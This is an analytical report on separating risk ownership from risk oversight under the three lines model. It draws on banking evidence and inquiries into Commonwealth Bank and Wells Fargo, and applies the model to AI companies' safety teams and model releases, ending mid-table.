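# Separating risk ownership from risk oversight in companies that build and use AI

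## What are the three lines, and who owns a risk?

The three lines model divides the work of managing risk inside an organisation among three groups. The people who run an activity own the risks it creates. A separate group, usually called risk management or compliance, sets standards for how the owners handle those risks, monitors them and challenges their decisions. Internal auditors, who belong to neither group, examine whether the arrangement works and report to the board of directors. The model is almost universal in finance, according to *The 3 Lines Model* (2023), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for wholesale markets. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, proposed applying the model to companies that build AI.

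The division addresses two problems. A manager who earns money from an activity has a reason to underrate its dangers, so someone else should assess them too. But when several groups assess the same risk, each can assume that another is handling it. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, was concerned with this second problem when it published the best-known version of the model in 2013. It warned that discussions among risk specialists could turn into a constant argument about who was responsible for a task.

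### The vocabulary

A *risk owner* is the named person who runs the activity that creates a risk, must keep that risk within agreed limits, and answers for the outcome. Requiring a named person is stricter than the IIA's usage, which gives ownership to operational managers as a class. The FMSB notes that since March 2016, UK banks have had to assign responsibilities to specific senior individuals, whom regulators hold directly accountable for failures in their areas.

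*Risk oversight* means setting standards for how others manage a risk, and monitoring and challenging them, without running the activity. Overseers answer for their oversight rather than for the risk itself. If a loan goes bad, the lender answers for the loan, and the credit officer who reviewed it answers for the quality of the review.

Oversight is worth little unless it can change decisions. *Effective challenge* means critical review by people with the independence, competence and standing to do so. A reviewer without independence keeps quiet, one without competence misses the flaw, and one without standing points it out but is overruled. In *Risk management and internal audit*, the UK's Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors concedes that the three lines model cannot guarantee success where such challenge is inadequate. It cites a parliamentary commission that in 2013 partly blamed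 the model's failure in banks on blurred lines.

Some risk always remains after the safeguards are in place. *Risk acceptance* is a recorded decision to proceed despite that remaining risk, made by someone with the authority to do so. Under the IIA's model, that authority starts with the board, which decides how much risk the organisation will bear and delegates the remaining decisions to management. A reviewer who finds that the safeguards meet the standard has not accepted the remaining risk.

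*Assurance* here means independent, evidence-based reporting to the board on whether risk management works. The IIA's definition is broader and includes management's statements about its own performance, though the IIA ranks internal audit's assurance as the most objective. The narrower definition avoids treating a risk owner's report on their own work as an independent check.

### The 2013 and 2020 versions

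*The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (IIA, 2013) sorts an organisation's functions into those that own and manage risks, those that oversee risks, and those that provide independent assurance. The IIA revised the model in 2020, changing how strictly an organisation must separate these groups more than it changed who owns a risk.

| | 2013 version | 2020 version |
| --- | --- | --- |
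| Board | Stands outside the lines, which serve it and senior management | Has a defined role: sets the appetite for risk, delegates to management, oversees internal audit |
| People who run the activity (first line) | Own and manage risks; correct failed controls | Remain responsible for managing risk; report to the board on outcomes |
| Risk and compliance functions (second line) | Limited independence; report mainly to management | Part of management; their heads may also report directly to the board |
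| Internal audit (third line) | Reports to the board and senior management | Answers to the board, which hires and fires its head |
| Combining the roles | For exceptional situations, especially in small organisations | First and second line roles may be blended or separate; audit stays independent of management |

The IIA explained its reasons for the revision in a commentary, *The Three Lines Model*. A review that began in January 2019 drew comments from more than 2,000 practitioners. Critics had complained that "lines" suggested silos, that the old diagram showed the board as detached from the organisation, and that the model was a poor fit for small or unregulated organisations. The IIA dropped "defense" because managing risk also helps an organisation achieve its goals. It kept "lines" because the word was familiar, but redefined the lines as roles, so one team, or even one person, can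 now hold both first and second line roles. In 2013 the IIA had treated combining roles this way as something to explain to the board and perhaps undo later.

Ownership of risk stayed with the managers who run the business. The IIA holds that they remain responsible for managing risk even where financial regulators require the chief risk officer, the executive who heads the risk function, to report directly to the board. It also holds that people in second line roles are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting lines.

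According to the IIA's commentary, overseers who only advise, monitor and report are doing something close to an auditor's work. Once they also determine limits or set policy, they become part of management's decisions, or "in the kitchen making sausages", as the IIA puts it. They can then no longer claim to judge those limits from outside, but setting a limit doesn't make them owners of the risk. The IIA uses "management" to cover both the lender and the credit officer, and the position paper places responsibility for the risk with first line roles.

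A new statement replaced the 2020 text on July 8, 2026, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026). Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, found the core structure intact, with more on accountability, independence and coordination. Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a commentary from a risk software vendor, found no material difference from 2020. The new statement describes second line roles as providing specialised expertise, support, monitoring and challenge. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines*, the governance writer Norman Marks points out that this description also fits the finance department, information security and arguably production supervisors. He treats the wording as new, but the 2020 paper has almost the same words, so his objection applies to it too. It is a good objection,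 because owners often have expertise and offer support too, and a description based on those two things can't distinguish them from overseers.

### One loan and one model release

People's work is a better guide to whether they own a risk than their department's name. Suppose a lending manager at a bank wants to lend £4 million to a haulage company for new lorries. For her, owning the risk means studying the company's accounts, judging whether it can repay, proposing an interest rate and negotiating the collateral. After the money goes out, it also means watching the repayments and acting if one is late.

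The credit risk function oversees the lending manager's work. Before she met the customer, its staff had written the rule on how lenders must test a borrower's cash flow and capped the share of the bank's lending that can go to haulage. A credit officer now reads her application, notices that the forecast assumes flat fuel prices, and asks her to rerun it with rising prices. She does so, asks for more collateral, and records her decision to proceed with the remaining risk if it falls within the authority the bank has given her. If it doesn't, someone more senior in the lending business decides.

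A year later an internal auditor pulls a sample of loan files that includes this one. He checks whether lenders ran the cash-flow test and whether the credit officers' objections ever changed anything, and he reports his findings to the board's audit committee. He does not reconsider whether the haulage company should have received the loan.

If the credit officer instead rings the haulage company herself, redraws the repayment schedule and then reviews the result, she has begun to run the activity and is reviewing her own work. The IIA bars auditors from giving assurance on anything they are, or recently were, responsible for, but it has no equally plain rule for risk functions. In 2013 it expected that risk functions would sometimes modify controls directly, and gave this as one reason they could not offer the board truly independent analysis.

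The same sorting works, up to a point, for an AI company about to release a new model. Schuett says the owners would identify the risks, estimate their likelihood and severity, and reduce them, for example by training the model further on selected data or by offering it only through an interface that the company controls. In his account, responsibility starts with the product manager or research project lead and rises to the executive in charge of products or research. Whoever leads the release proposes the date, chooses the safeguards, and has to respond when users find a way around them.

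The people overseeing the release would write the standard it has to meet, such as how much help with making a pathogen the model may give before stronger safeguards are required. They would also ask whether the testers had tried hard enough to draw out what the model can do, and dispute the result if they hadn't. An auditor would check that the tests on file were run on the version customers received, and would tell the board whether objections had reached the decision-maker.

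A *safety team*, meaning any group in an AI company that studies, tests for or reduces harm from its models, whatever its title, is hard to classify as an owner or an overseer of risk. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is part of building the product, so it is an owner's work. Setting the threshold for danger is oversight. Testing could be either. If the release lead orders a test to find and fix faults, the testers are doing an owner's work, but if a separate group runs the same test to check the release lead's claims, that group is overseeing. One researcher might do all of this in a single week. The bank's credit officer can more easily stay separate from the work being overseen, because reading a loan application does not change the borrower.

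### Where the model came from

Nobody has established who invented the three lines model. *The practice of Risk Oversight since the Global Financial Crisis* (Zhivitskaya, 2015), a doctoral thesis based on interviews and fieldwork in London financial firms, reports theories that the phrase came from the military or sport. Zhivitskaya searched the web for uses before 2003 and found mostly results about immunology and warfare.

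The idea is a little easier to trace than the name. Zhivitskaya points to *Enhancing Corporate Governance for Banking Organisations* (1999), in which the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international committee of bank supervisors, asked for four forms of oversight: by the board, by people outside the daily running of a business area, by direct line supervision, and by independent risk management and audit functions. This closely resembles the later model, except that the committee grouped risk management with audit and the later model depends on separating them.

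The name "three lines of defence" appears in a July 2003 report by the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator. The actuary Louise Pryor noted that the report drew on discussions with 22 firms. The FSA observed that a number of firms had adopted the approach, with business managers, risk functions and internal audit each reporting to different executives. Audit therefore reported to an executive at this stage, and the direct line to the board that the IIA insists on came from elsewhere. Turner (2022), in *Three lines of defence*, reasonably infers that firms took up the model before any regulator told them to. Schuett mentions a paper by the economist Roman Kräussl, also from 2003, as a possible first use. On Zhivitskaya's reading it was not, because Kräussl's lines were market discipline, supervision and surveillance of the whole financial system, and did not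 divide up work inside a firm.

The term spread after the financial crisis of 2008. The chairman of one risk committee told Zhivitskaya that he had heard little of it until 2007 or 2008, after twelve or thirteen years in banking. By 2010 the FSA was writing that it had "long stressed" the importance of an independent risk oversight function, although she could find no earlier mention of "risk oversight" in its public documents. Rules followed in many places. Central Bank of Bahrain's *Senior Management* (2014) requires firms to be able to show that their three lines operate satisfactorily. Zhivitskaya leaves open how much all this changed risk management itself and how much it repackaged structures that firms already had. The change was real at one firm she observed in 2012, where the chief risk officer, who had once reported only to the head of a business, now reported to the chief executive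 and to the board's risk committee.

### How many organisations use it

Schuett cites two surveys. In the first, from 2015, 75% of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries said their organisation followed the model as the IIA describes it. The researchers excluded respondents who said they did not know the model, which probably raised the figure. In the second, 88% of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland said they had implemented the model, rising to 96% among financial institutions. Schuett dates the second survey to 2021, but *Coordination challenges in implementing the three lines of defense model* (Bantleon, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2020), which reports it, first appeared in September 2020, so the responses must have been collected before then.

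Both surveys polled internal auditors, whose professional body promotes the model, and neither measured results. An organisation counts as an adopter whether or not its risk function stops bad decisions. In a 2026 survey by the publisher Wolters Kluwer of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals, reported in the IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), only 9% said their organisation had a mature system for coordinating the checks done by its different functions. That is a more demanding standard than having three lines, but the finding suggests that "implemented" can describe very different levels of practice. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the model reduces risk, and Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018), in *Three Lines of Defence*, call its effectiveness untested.

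An AI company considering the three lines model therefore has to answer two questions, however popular the model is. The first is whether separating risk ownership from oversight suits AI safety work, since the people best able to judge an AI system's dangers may also be the ones who build its safeguards. The second is whether a safety team can impose binding *conditions* on a release without becoming the owner of the risk. Conditions are testable requirements that a risk owner must meet before or during an activity. Risk owners can easily ignore a safety team that only advises, but a team that makes every decision has become the owner itself.

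## Does an independent risk function reduce losses in banks?

Banks are a good place to test whether separating risk ownership from risk oversight works, because they record which loans go bad and listed banks publish details about who manages their risks. The evidence favours independent risk managers who can refuse a deal or are senior enough to prevail in a disagreement. It gives little support to appointing a chief risk officer merely because the law requires one. Almost nobody has tested the three lines model as a whole.

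### Why a second person might help

A lending manager who earns a bonus for each loan is paid in the year she makes it, but the loan may take several years to go bad. Most of the loss then falls on the bank's shareholders, or on its creditors and taxpayers if the bank collapses. Even an honest manager can give those losses too little weight. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, give two reasons why outsiders are unlikely to restrain her. Deposit insurance and the hope of a government rescue give a bank's creditors little reason to watch it closely. Outsiders also struggle to tell whether profits come from skill or from risking a rare disaster that hasn't happened yet.

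A loan officer is also a poor judge of loans she has already made. The reasoning that led her to a mistake will probably seem just as sound when she reads it again, and admitting the mistake would damage her reputation. *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) cites a 2010 study by Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, which found that concern for reputation made loan officers reluctant to report bad news about borrowers they had handled in earlier years. Rotating the officers reduced the problem.

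One remedy is to pay lenders for loans that perform well. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) summarises an experiment by Cole and colleagues in which loan officers paid this way screened applicants harder and took less credit risk. According to Berg, most banks instead pay lenders for volume and employ risk managers to argue the other side. The economists Dewatripont and Tirole had shown in theory that two people with opposing goals can produce a better decision than one person weighing everything alone. Courts rely on the same idea when prosecution and defence each make their strongest case, as did the Catholic Church when an official argued against a candidate for sainthood.

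### Why it might not

Adding checkers can also make each of them less careful. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards to a nuclear site could make it less secure. Guards might slacken because they trusted one another, or share the same weakness, and managers might take bigger risks because they felt well protected. Davies and Zhivitskaya, quoted by Schuett, raise a similar worry about the three lines model: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

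People may also work less carefully because they resent being checked. In laboratory experiments by Falk and Kosfeld, which Berg discusses, some participants put in less effort when they felt controlled. If lending staff react the same way to risk managers, adding a second check would make the first one less careful.

### The arithmetic of two reviewers

Suppose one careful reviewer catches 80 of every 100 faulty loans. A second reviewer who catches 80% of the remaining 20 will find 16, so the pair misses only 4. For the second reviewer to be worthless, the pair would have to slacken enough to miss another 16.

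If both reviewers become less careful and each catches a share *q* of the faults, the pair misses (1 − *q*)² of them. The pair does worse than one careful reviewer when (1 − *q*)² is greater than 0.2, or when *q* is below about 0.55. Both reviewers would have to get much worse, going from catching 80% of faults to barely more than half. If the lender stops checking altogether but the risk manager still catches 80%, the pair misses 20%, the same as one careful reviewer.

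| Situation | Faults missed out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| One careful reviewer | 20 |
| Two careful reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated | 4 |
| Two reviewers who each slacken to 55% | 20 |
| Two careful reviewers, but the second sees only half the cases | 12 |
| Two careful reviewers who are both blind to the same 10 faults | 11 |

Partial coverage greatly weakens the second review. If the second reviewer sees only half the cases, 10 of the 20 faults the lender missed in the first review never reach her. She catches 8 of the other 10, so the pair misses 12. Partial coverage also leaves less room for the first review to get worse. If the lender's catch rate falls from 80% to below 67%, the pair does worse than one careful reviewer.

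Shared blind spots are harder to fix. Suppose that 10 of the 100 faults are invisible to anyone who relies on the bank's usual data, and that each reviewer still catches 80 of the other 90. The pair then misses about 11 faults. Adding a third reviewer with the same data reduces that only to about 10. A risk manager in a separate department with a different boss is formally independent, but if she uses the lender's figures and assumptions, she will miss much of what the lender missed.

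All of this leaves out the cost of refusing good loans. If each of two reviewers turns away 10% of sound applicants, and either can reject a loan, together they turn away 19%.

### Giving risk managers a veto

Berg studied what a second reviewer achieves, using records of 76,372 mortgage applications to a large European bank between February 2008 and September 2011. The bank's loan officers earned more if they lent more. Its risk managers, who all worked in one city and never spoke to borrowers, earned fixed salaries. Software graded each applicant from 1 (best) to 12 and calculated the loan as a percentage of the home's value. Loan officers could approve safer combinations of the two on their own, but a risk manager had the final say on riskier ones.

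Until the end of April 2009, the bank's risk managers reviewed only loans that exceeded the value of the home. From May they also reviewed applicants with grades 6 to 8 who wanted to borrow between 90% and 100% of the home's value, and some grade 8 applicants who wanted to borrow less. Berg could therefore compare how the newly reviewed kinds of loan performed before and after the change, using loans the change didn't affect as a control. The odds of default within two years fell by almost 60% more among the newly reviewed kinds of loan than among the unaffected loans.

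He also compared borrowers on either side of the new line. Among people borrowing 90% to 100% of the home's value after May 2009, 4.36% of those with grade 5, whom a loan officer could approve alone, defaulted. Only 2.54% of those with grade 6 defaulted, although they were rated as riskier, and their loans had to go through a risk manager. After adjusting for the general trend in defaults across grades, Berg estimated that the risk managers had cut the default rate by 2.8 percentage points.

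Some loan officers altered the figures they had entered, which could keep an application on the side of the cutoff where they made the decision themselves. The bank's system kept the original entries, so Berg could sort applicants by those instead. In the model he used for this check, the estimated reduction shrank from 3.3 percentage points to 2.9, which is still large.

The risk managers achieved this while approving about four in five of the applications they saw. In a rough calculation, Berg assumes that review halves a default rate of 5%. Out of 100 applications, the risk managers approve 80, of which 2 default. If refusals explain the whole improvement, 3 of the 20 refused applicants would have defaulted and 17 would have kept paying for at least two years. On these figures, the risk managers caught 60% of the future defaulters and turned away nearly six reliable borrowers for each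 defaulter they caught.

Berg argues that this was still worth doing, because the bank earned a margin of only about 1% a year. He puts the default rate among refused applicants at 15% over two years, which matches the 3 in 20 above, but the formula in his paper, which assumes that the bank lost a third of the applications, gives 10%. His conclusion holds at the lower rate too. With 5% defaulting each year and an expected recovery of about 69% of what was owed on loans of this kind, the bank would have lost roughly 1.5% a year, more than its 1% margin.

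This is the strongest evidence that a separate risk function prevents losses, but it comes from one bank's mortgages in and after a financial crisis, and the comparison across the dividing line rests on only a few grades. More fundamentally, the bank never tried a second reviewer who was paid for volume. Berg attributes the improvement to the risk managers' opposing incentives. There is some support for this, because the effect was the same whether or not the loan officer was experienced, so the risk managers' greater experience doesn't seem to explain it. But a second loan officer with a veto might have stopped some of the same loans. The study is therefore stronger evidence for giving a second person the power to refuse loans than for making that person independent.

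### Lenders who know they will be checked

Mortgage lending relies heavily on pay slips and property valuations, which are fairly hard to manipulate. Lending to small businesses depends more on judgement, and a second reviewer seems to achieve less in that setting. Brown and colleagues studied 10,568 credit ratings that 580 loan officers at six Swiss banks gave to small businesses between 2006 and 2013. Software produced part of each rating from the company's accounts, and the loan officer supplied the rest by answering seven questions on matters such as the quality of the company's managers. The loan officer could override the result if she gave reasons. About three-quarters of the ratings then needed a credit officer's approval, and the loan officer could tell in advance which ones.

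Loan officers were just as likely to use their discretion when someone else would check their ratings as when their own rating was final, contrary to the worry that they would slacken. But they used it to propose higher ratings. Credit officers expected this and marked the ratings down, though not enough to offset the inflation fully. The more experienced loan officers had learned to inflate the parts of a rating that a credit officer was least likely to correct. The final ratings were no better informed than those that nobody had checked.

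The arithmetic above assumes that the second reviewer catches 80% of the faults that reach her, whatever kind they are. A lender who chooses what to show her can lower that rate, especially for the faults he wants to hide. Brown and colleagues mention a study by Mosk in which loan officers manipulated information less when decisions moved up to managers whose goals resembled their own. This makes a risk function harder to design, because opposing interests give a reviewer more reason to look hard but also give the people under review more reason to mislead her.

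The Swiss evidence also has limits. At three of the banks more than 90% of ratings needed approval, and at two almost none did, so much of the comparison is between different banks. Brown and colleagues also measured the quality of ratings rather than loan losses. Even so, their credit officers may be a better guide to other industries than Berg's risk managers. An AI company's safety team that must rely on the product team's account of its tests is in much the same position as a credit officer reading a loan officer's opinion of a company's management.

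### Do stronger risk functions make whole banks safer?

Studies of individual loans show little about whether a strong risk function protects a bank as a whole, because a bank can make excellent mortgage decisions and still lose heavily in trading. Ellul and Yerramilli studied this larger question in 72 of the largest listed bank holding companies (companies that own one or more banks) in the United States, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets. They used public filings to score the strength of each company's risk function for every year from 1994 to 2009.

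Four parts of the score concern the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether any independent member of the board committee that oversaw risk had experience in finance, and whether that committee met more often than average. The outcome was *tail risk*, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. For the average company this was 4.7%.

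Companies with stronger risk functions had lower tail risk the following year. A rise of one standard deviation in the score, a typical difference between companies, was associated with a 5.4% to 13.2% reduction, depending on the statistical model. That would reduce an average bad-day fall of 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%. The difference is modest, but it was also present during the financial crisis. Companies that scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008, and their tail risk was about 11% lower for each standard deviation.

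Cautious banks may both hire powerful risk officers and take fewer risks, so that the officers get credit for caution that was there before they arrived. Ellul and Yerramilli take this objection seriously, and some of their results support it. After the Russian financial crisis of 1998, the companies with the worst share price falls did not strengthen their risk functions any more than the others did, so a bank's attitude to risk seems hard to change.

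Ellul and Yerramilli tried to deal with the objection in two main ways. First, they compared each company with itself in different years, which removes any permanent difference in culture. The link between risk functions and tail risk remained. But a board that becomes nervous might promote its risk officer and sell its riskiest assets in the same year. So they also predicted each company's score from how much other companies of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000, reasoning that those companies' decisions shouldn't reflect this board's worries. The link remained, which helps their case, but banks of similar size may well face similar pressures, and they concede that it is very difficult to separate the two explanations.

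Ellul and Yerramilli's results are also less useful as a guide to designing a risk function than they look. When they compared each company with itself over time, the combined score predicted tail risk, but neither the chief risk officer's pay nor the quality of the board's oversight did so on its own. Companies with strong risk functions seemed to hold fewer of the mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but this result lost its statistical significance once Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for the very largest companies holding disproportionately many. Limiting those holdings was the most obvious way for a risk officer to protect a bank, so the weak evidence for this leaves some doubt about how the protection worked.

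A chief risk officer's standing depends on whom the officer reports to as well as on pay. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, found that between July 2007 and December 2008, banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board of directors had better share returns and profits than other banks, while banks whose chief risk officer reported to the chief executive had worse returns. Their explanation is that the interests of a chief executive who wants growth may conflict with the risk officer's.

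This is close to the IIA's 2020 model, which allows heads of second line functions to report to the board. The evidence for it is thin, though. The full sample had 372 banks, but Aebi and colleagues could establish the reporting line only among 85 of the larger ones. The chief risk officer reported to the board at seven of those and to the chief executive at six. If two or three of these banks had fared differently, the result might have disappeared. Aebi and colleagues also had no good way to account for why a bank chose one reporting line over another.

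Aebi and colleagues also found that neither having a chief risk officer among a bank's top executives nor having a dedicated risk committee made a significant difference to its share returns in the crisis. Banks with more independent directors did no better, and in some of the models they did worse. Aebi and colleagues suspect that boards had pushed their banks to take profitable risks before the crisis. If so, a direct line to the board helps only to the extent that the board is willing to hear bad news.

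### When the law requires a risk officer

If powerful risk officers make banks safer, a law requiring banks to appoint them might do the same. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and the rules that followed it required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to set up a risk committee of directors, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that had already made them. They also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it.

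The researchers found no sign that the new committees reduced risk. The new chief risk officers seemed to increase it. The volatility of their banks' shares rose, relative to the comparison banks, by 23% of the median bank's volatility, though this result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009. They later extended the data to 2018 and summarised the results in *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023). Of 120 versions of the analysis, 83% showed no significant effect, 14% showed significantly higher risk and 3% showed significantly lower risk, a share that chance alone could easily produce.

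These results cast doubt on the idea that requiring a risk officer makes a bank safe, but they don't prove that risk officers are useless. In the 2019 analysis, only 14 banks had to set up a committee, and only four had to appoint a chief risk officer. A sample that small could easily miss a benefit of the size that Ellul and Yerramilli report. The banks that already had these functions had also seen a larger rise in risk during the crisis, so their risk had further to fall afterwards. That would make the newly compliant banks look worse by comparison, even if their new risk officers helped somewhat.

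The study also measured whether a company had a chief risk officer, but could not measure whether that person was good at the job or whether anyone listened to them. Ellul and Yerramilli counted a wide range of job titles as chief risk officers, and by 2008 every company in their sample had one, so the differences they found in the crisis came from the officer's rank and pay and the board's involvement. Both studies could well be right if a chief risk officer helps only when they have real power.

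Balasubramanyan and colleagues describe two earlier studies that are also discouraging. Hines and Peters studied financial institutions that chose to form risk committees between 1994 and 2008, and concluded that the committees were largely symbolic. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin found that banks which hired a chief risk officer between 1995 and 2010 then took more risk with derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. They attribute this to *moral licensing*, the tendency of people who feel they have acted responsibly to allow themselves more freedom afterwards. This resembles Sagan's point that managers may take more risk when they feel well protected.

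The rise in derivatives might have happened without the appointment, because a bank that plans to expand its derivatives business has a good reason to hire a chief risk officer first. Consistent with this, Ellul and Yerramilli found that companies with larger derivatives trading operations tended to have stronger risk functions. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat the appointment itself as a safeguard.

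A more recent American study, *Risk governance*, looked at what boards do rather than whom they appoint. Bank holding companies whose boards adopted formal practices for deciding how much risk to take performed significantly better, and the study also links these practices to tail risk. Like the results from the financial crisis, these findings are associations, and well-run banks may be more likely to adopt such practices.

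### Senior risk managers and the three lines model

There is reasonable support for the claim that independent and senior risk managers reduce losses, but this doesn't show that the three lines model does. Showing that would require comparing firms that use the whole arrangement with similar firms that don't, and none of these bank studies does so. They measure a veto over mortgages, an executive's pay or the existence of a committee. A bank could have all of those without dividing its work into three lines. It could also have three lines on paper and a junior risk officer whom everyone ignores.

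Davies and Zhivitskaya called the model untested, and Schuett also quotes Power, Ashby and Palermo, who wrote in 2013 that it was "not based on any clear evidence". The later bank studies give no reason to revise those judgements, because they too examine only parts of the model. The closest to a test that Schuett found is a 2022 study by Andersen, Sax and Giannozzi of the 500 largest companies in Denmark. Companies that followed first and second line practices more closely had better financial results. But a company can also improve its financial results by taking more risk, so this is weak evidence that the practices improve risk management.

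Schuett suggests some reasons for the lack of evidence. Researchers can't assign companies to different structures at random, and the model is so flexible that two companies that claim to use it may have little in common. In finance, nearly every firm has adopted it, which leaves few others for comparison. Studies of internal audit exist, but a benefit from audit alone wouldn't show that the model as a whole works.

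The bank in Berg's study departed from the three lines model on who owns a risk. The model leaves the final decision with the lending side, but at this bank the risk manager made it on the riskier loans. When too many borrowers defaulted, people at the bank blamed "a failure of risk management" and not the loan officers. In effect, the overseers had taken over risk acceptance and, with it, much of the ownership. The arrangement cut defaults by more than half, but it also gave the people who found the borrowers and put together the applications little reason to care whether the loans were repaid.

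## How did risk ownership become blurred in banks?

In *Changing banking for good* (2013), the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a group of MPs and peers, partly blamed the three lines model for the failures of British banks. It found that many banks had adopted the model with regulators' encouragement, and that the model appeared to have promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It also found that responsibilities had blurred and that staff in risk, compliance and internal audit lacked the status to challenge the people doing the deals. Much of their work was following a process without using judgement.

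Senior executives benefited from the confusion. Their main excuse was ignorance, and those who couldn't claim ignorance said everyone had been party to the decision. The commission called this second excuse the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel in which all the suspects took part in the killing.

The FMSB, which represents the industry, viewed the model more favourably in 2023, calling it a force for good while acknowledging duplicated work and disputes over who was accountable. The commission did not compare banks that used the model with banks that didn't, and blurred responsibilities were only one of the faults it listed. Two later inquiries, each into a single bank, drew on emails and internal papers and show more clearly how responsibilities became blurred.

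### How a risk function ends up with the business's work

Before a bank has a credit risk function, a bad loan is clearly the lending manager's problem. Once the function exists, she may start to think of risk as its job. She may assume that a loan is safe enough if the function has approved it, and that the credit officer will find any faults in her application. The credit officer, meanwhile, often finds it quicker to correct a file than to send it back again.

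Each correction is sensible, but after a few years of them, credit officers are doing checks that lenders used to do and have less time to examine how well the lenders manage their risks. They would also be examining their own work, as would an AI company's safety team that reviewed model safeguards it had built. When a loan goes bad, the lender points out that the credit officers approved it, and they reply that the lender owned it. Something like this had happened at the bank in Berg's study.

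Risk ownership can blur in the same way between a bank and its regulator. British banks mis-sold payment protection insurance, which covers a borrower's repayments, to large numbers of customers. According to the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, senior executives had kept to their own interpretation of the regulator's detailed rules and neglected the broader duty to treat customers fairly. To the commission, the banks appeared to have outsourced their responsibility to the regulator.

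### Commonwealth Bank: overseers who did the owners' work

In August 2017, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) ordered an inquiry into Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA), the country's largest financial institution. The bank had been through a run of scandals, most recently a lawsuit by AUSTRAC, the government's financial intelligence agency, over weak controls against money laundering. For the *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia*, Laker, Broadbent and Samuel (2018) interviewed directors and staff, surveyed employees, and read the minutes of the board and the executive committee. They concentrated on operational and compliance risks, meaning losses from failed processes and penalties for breaking rules.

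Under CBA's version of the three lines, the business units owned these risks, but the risk function often did their work. In the first half of 2017, the bank discovered that risk staff in its home loan business were reviewing files, verifying information and making credit decisions, all of which was the lenders' job. A review of the whole bank a few months later found risk staff doing first line work in other units too. The bank already had too few compliance and operational risk staff, and it was using some of them for routine processing. Laker and colleagues concluded that this blurred who was accountable and left the risk function less time to review and challenge.

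The central operational risk team ran the project to bring the bank into line with anti-money-laundering law. One of the bank's most senior executives told the inquiry that this made the team accountable for compliance, although the bank's own model made the business units accountable. Between 2014 and 2016, several heads of business units had serious concerns about weaknesses in their own areas, and internal auditors issued three "Red" reports on the bank's controls against money laundering. The auditors kept finding that nobody owned the whole process and that staff didn't know which line was responsible for what.

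The confusion reached senior management. In an exchange of emails, a senior executive doubted that a colleague had felt accountable for a business unit's money laundering controls "all those years". The reply was that the executive, not the colleague, had been accountable, "under advice from Risk".

CBA also struggled to assign blame afterwards. In August 2016 a senior leader responded to a bad audit by arguing that only one person, someone in the risk function, should be held accountable for it. That November, a committee that decided whether to cut bonuses considered the bank's failure to send AUSTRAC certain transaction reports. The committee heard that it was hard to establish who had been responsible, and that the executives accountable for the machines involved had since left. In September 2017 the same committee heard that nobody could be held accountable for another failed project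 because its processes were too complex. The committee decided that it would no longer accept complexity as an excuse.

The bank's structure made all of this easier because each business unit could adapt the three lines to suit itself, and few wrote down how their version worked. Risks that crossed several units were especially likely to have no owner. The guide to managing operational risk ran to 119 pages. Until August 2017, the board relied on five measures of operational risk. Two of them recorded whether staff had logged or reported incidents on time, so a unit could do well on those two while its controls were failing.

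Blurred ownership was only part of the explanation. Laker and colleagues also blamed complacency after years of high profits, a collegial culture in which people avoided criticising one another, and a pay system with "little sting" for senior managers when things went wrong. Any of these could have left risks unattended even if everyone had known who owned them. The inquiry does establish that the risk function's willingness to do the work gave the business a reason to believe that the risk function now owned the risk too.

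In response, CBA moved work back from the retail bank's risk team to the business in February 2018 and transferred staff with it, which left the risk team much smaller. In May, APRA (2018) announced that the bank had also given a legally enforceable undertaking to fix the problems. In November 2020 APRA eased the extra capital requirement it had imposed for operational risk, and the following year Commonwealth Bank (2021) reported that it had completed its plan. These milestones show that the bank made the changes it had promised, but not that the changes reduced its failures.

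### Wells Fargo: a clear owner and confused overseers

At Wells Fargo, a large American bank, the businesses kept their own risk. Management believed that risks should stay where they arose, and credited this approach with helping the bank through the 2008 crisis. It told the heads of the businesses to "run it like you own it".

Carrie Tolstedt, who led the Community Bank and its branches, took this seriously. She set sales goals so high that her own leadership expected only half the regions to reach them. Some employees met their goals by selling customers products they didn't need or by opening accounts without permission. Between January 2011 and March 2016, the bank fired about 5,300 people for such violations. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the bank's independent directors, drew on 100 interviews and a search of more than 35 million documents.

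Tolstedt clearly owned the Community Bank's risks, but there was confusion among the people who should have been overseeing her. Each business had a group risk officer who reported to the head of that business, with only a secondary, "dotted-line" report to the central risk function. Claudia Russ Anderson held this post in the Community Bank. Michael Loughlin, the chief risk officer, depended on her for information about the branches and had no authority to order changes there. After a regional executive spoke to Loughlin about unrealistic goals in 2012, Tolstedt told the executive to stop talking to him.

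| Group | What it knew | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
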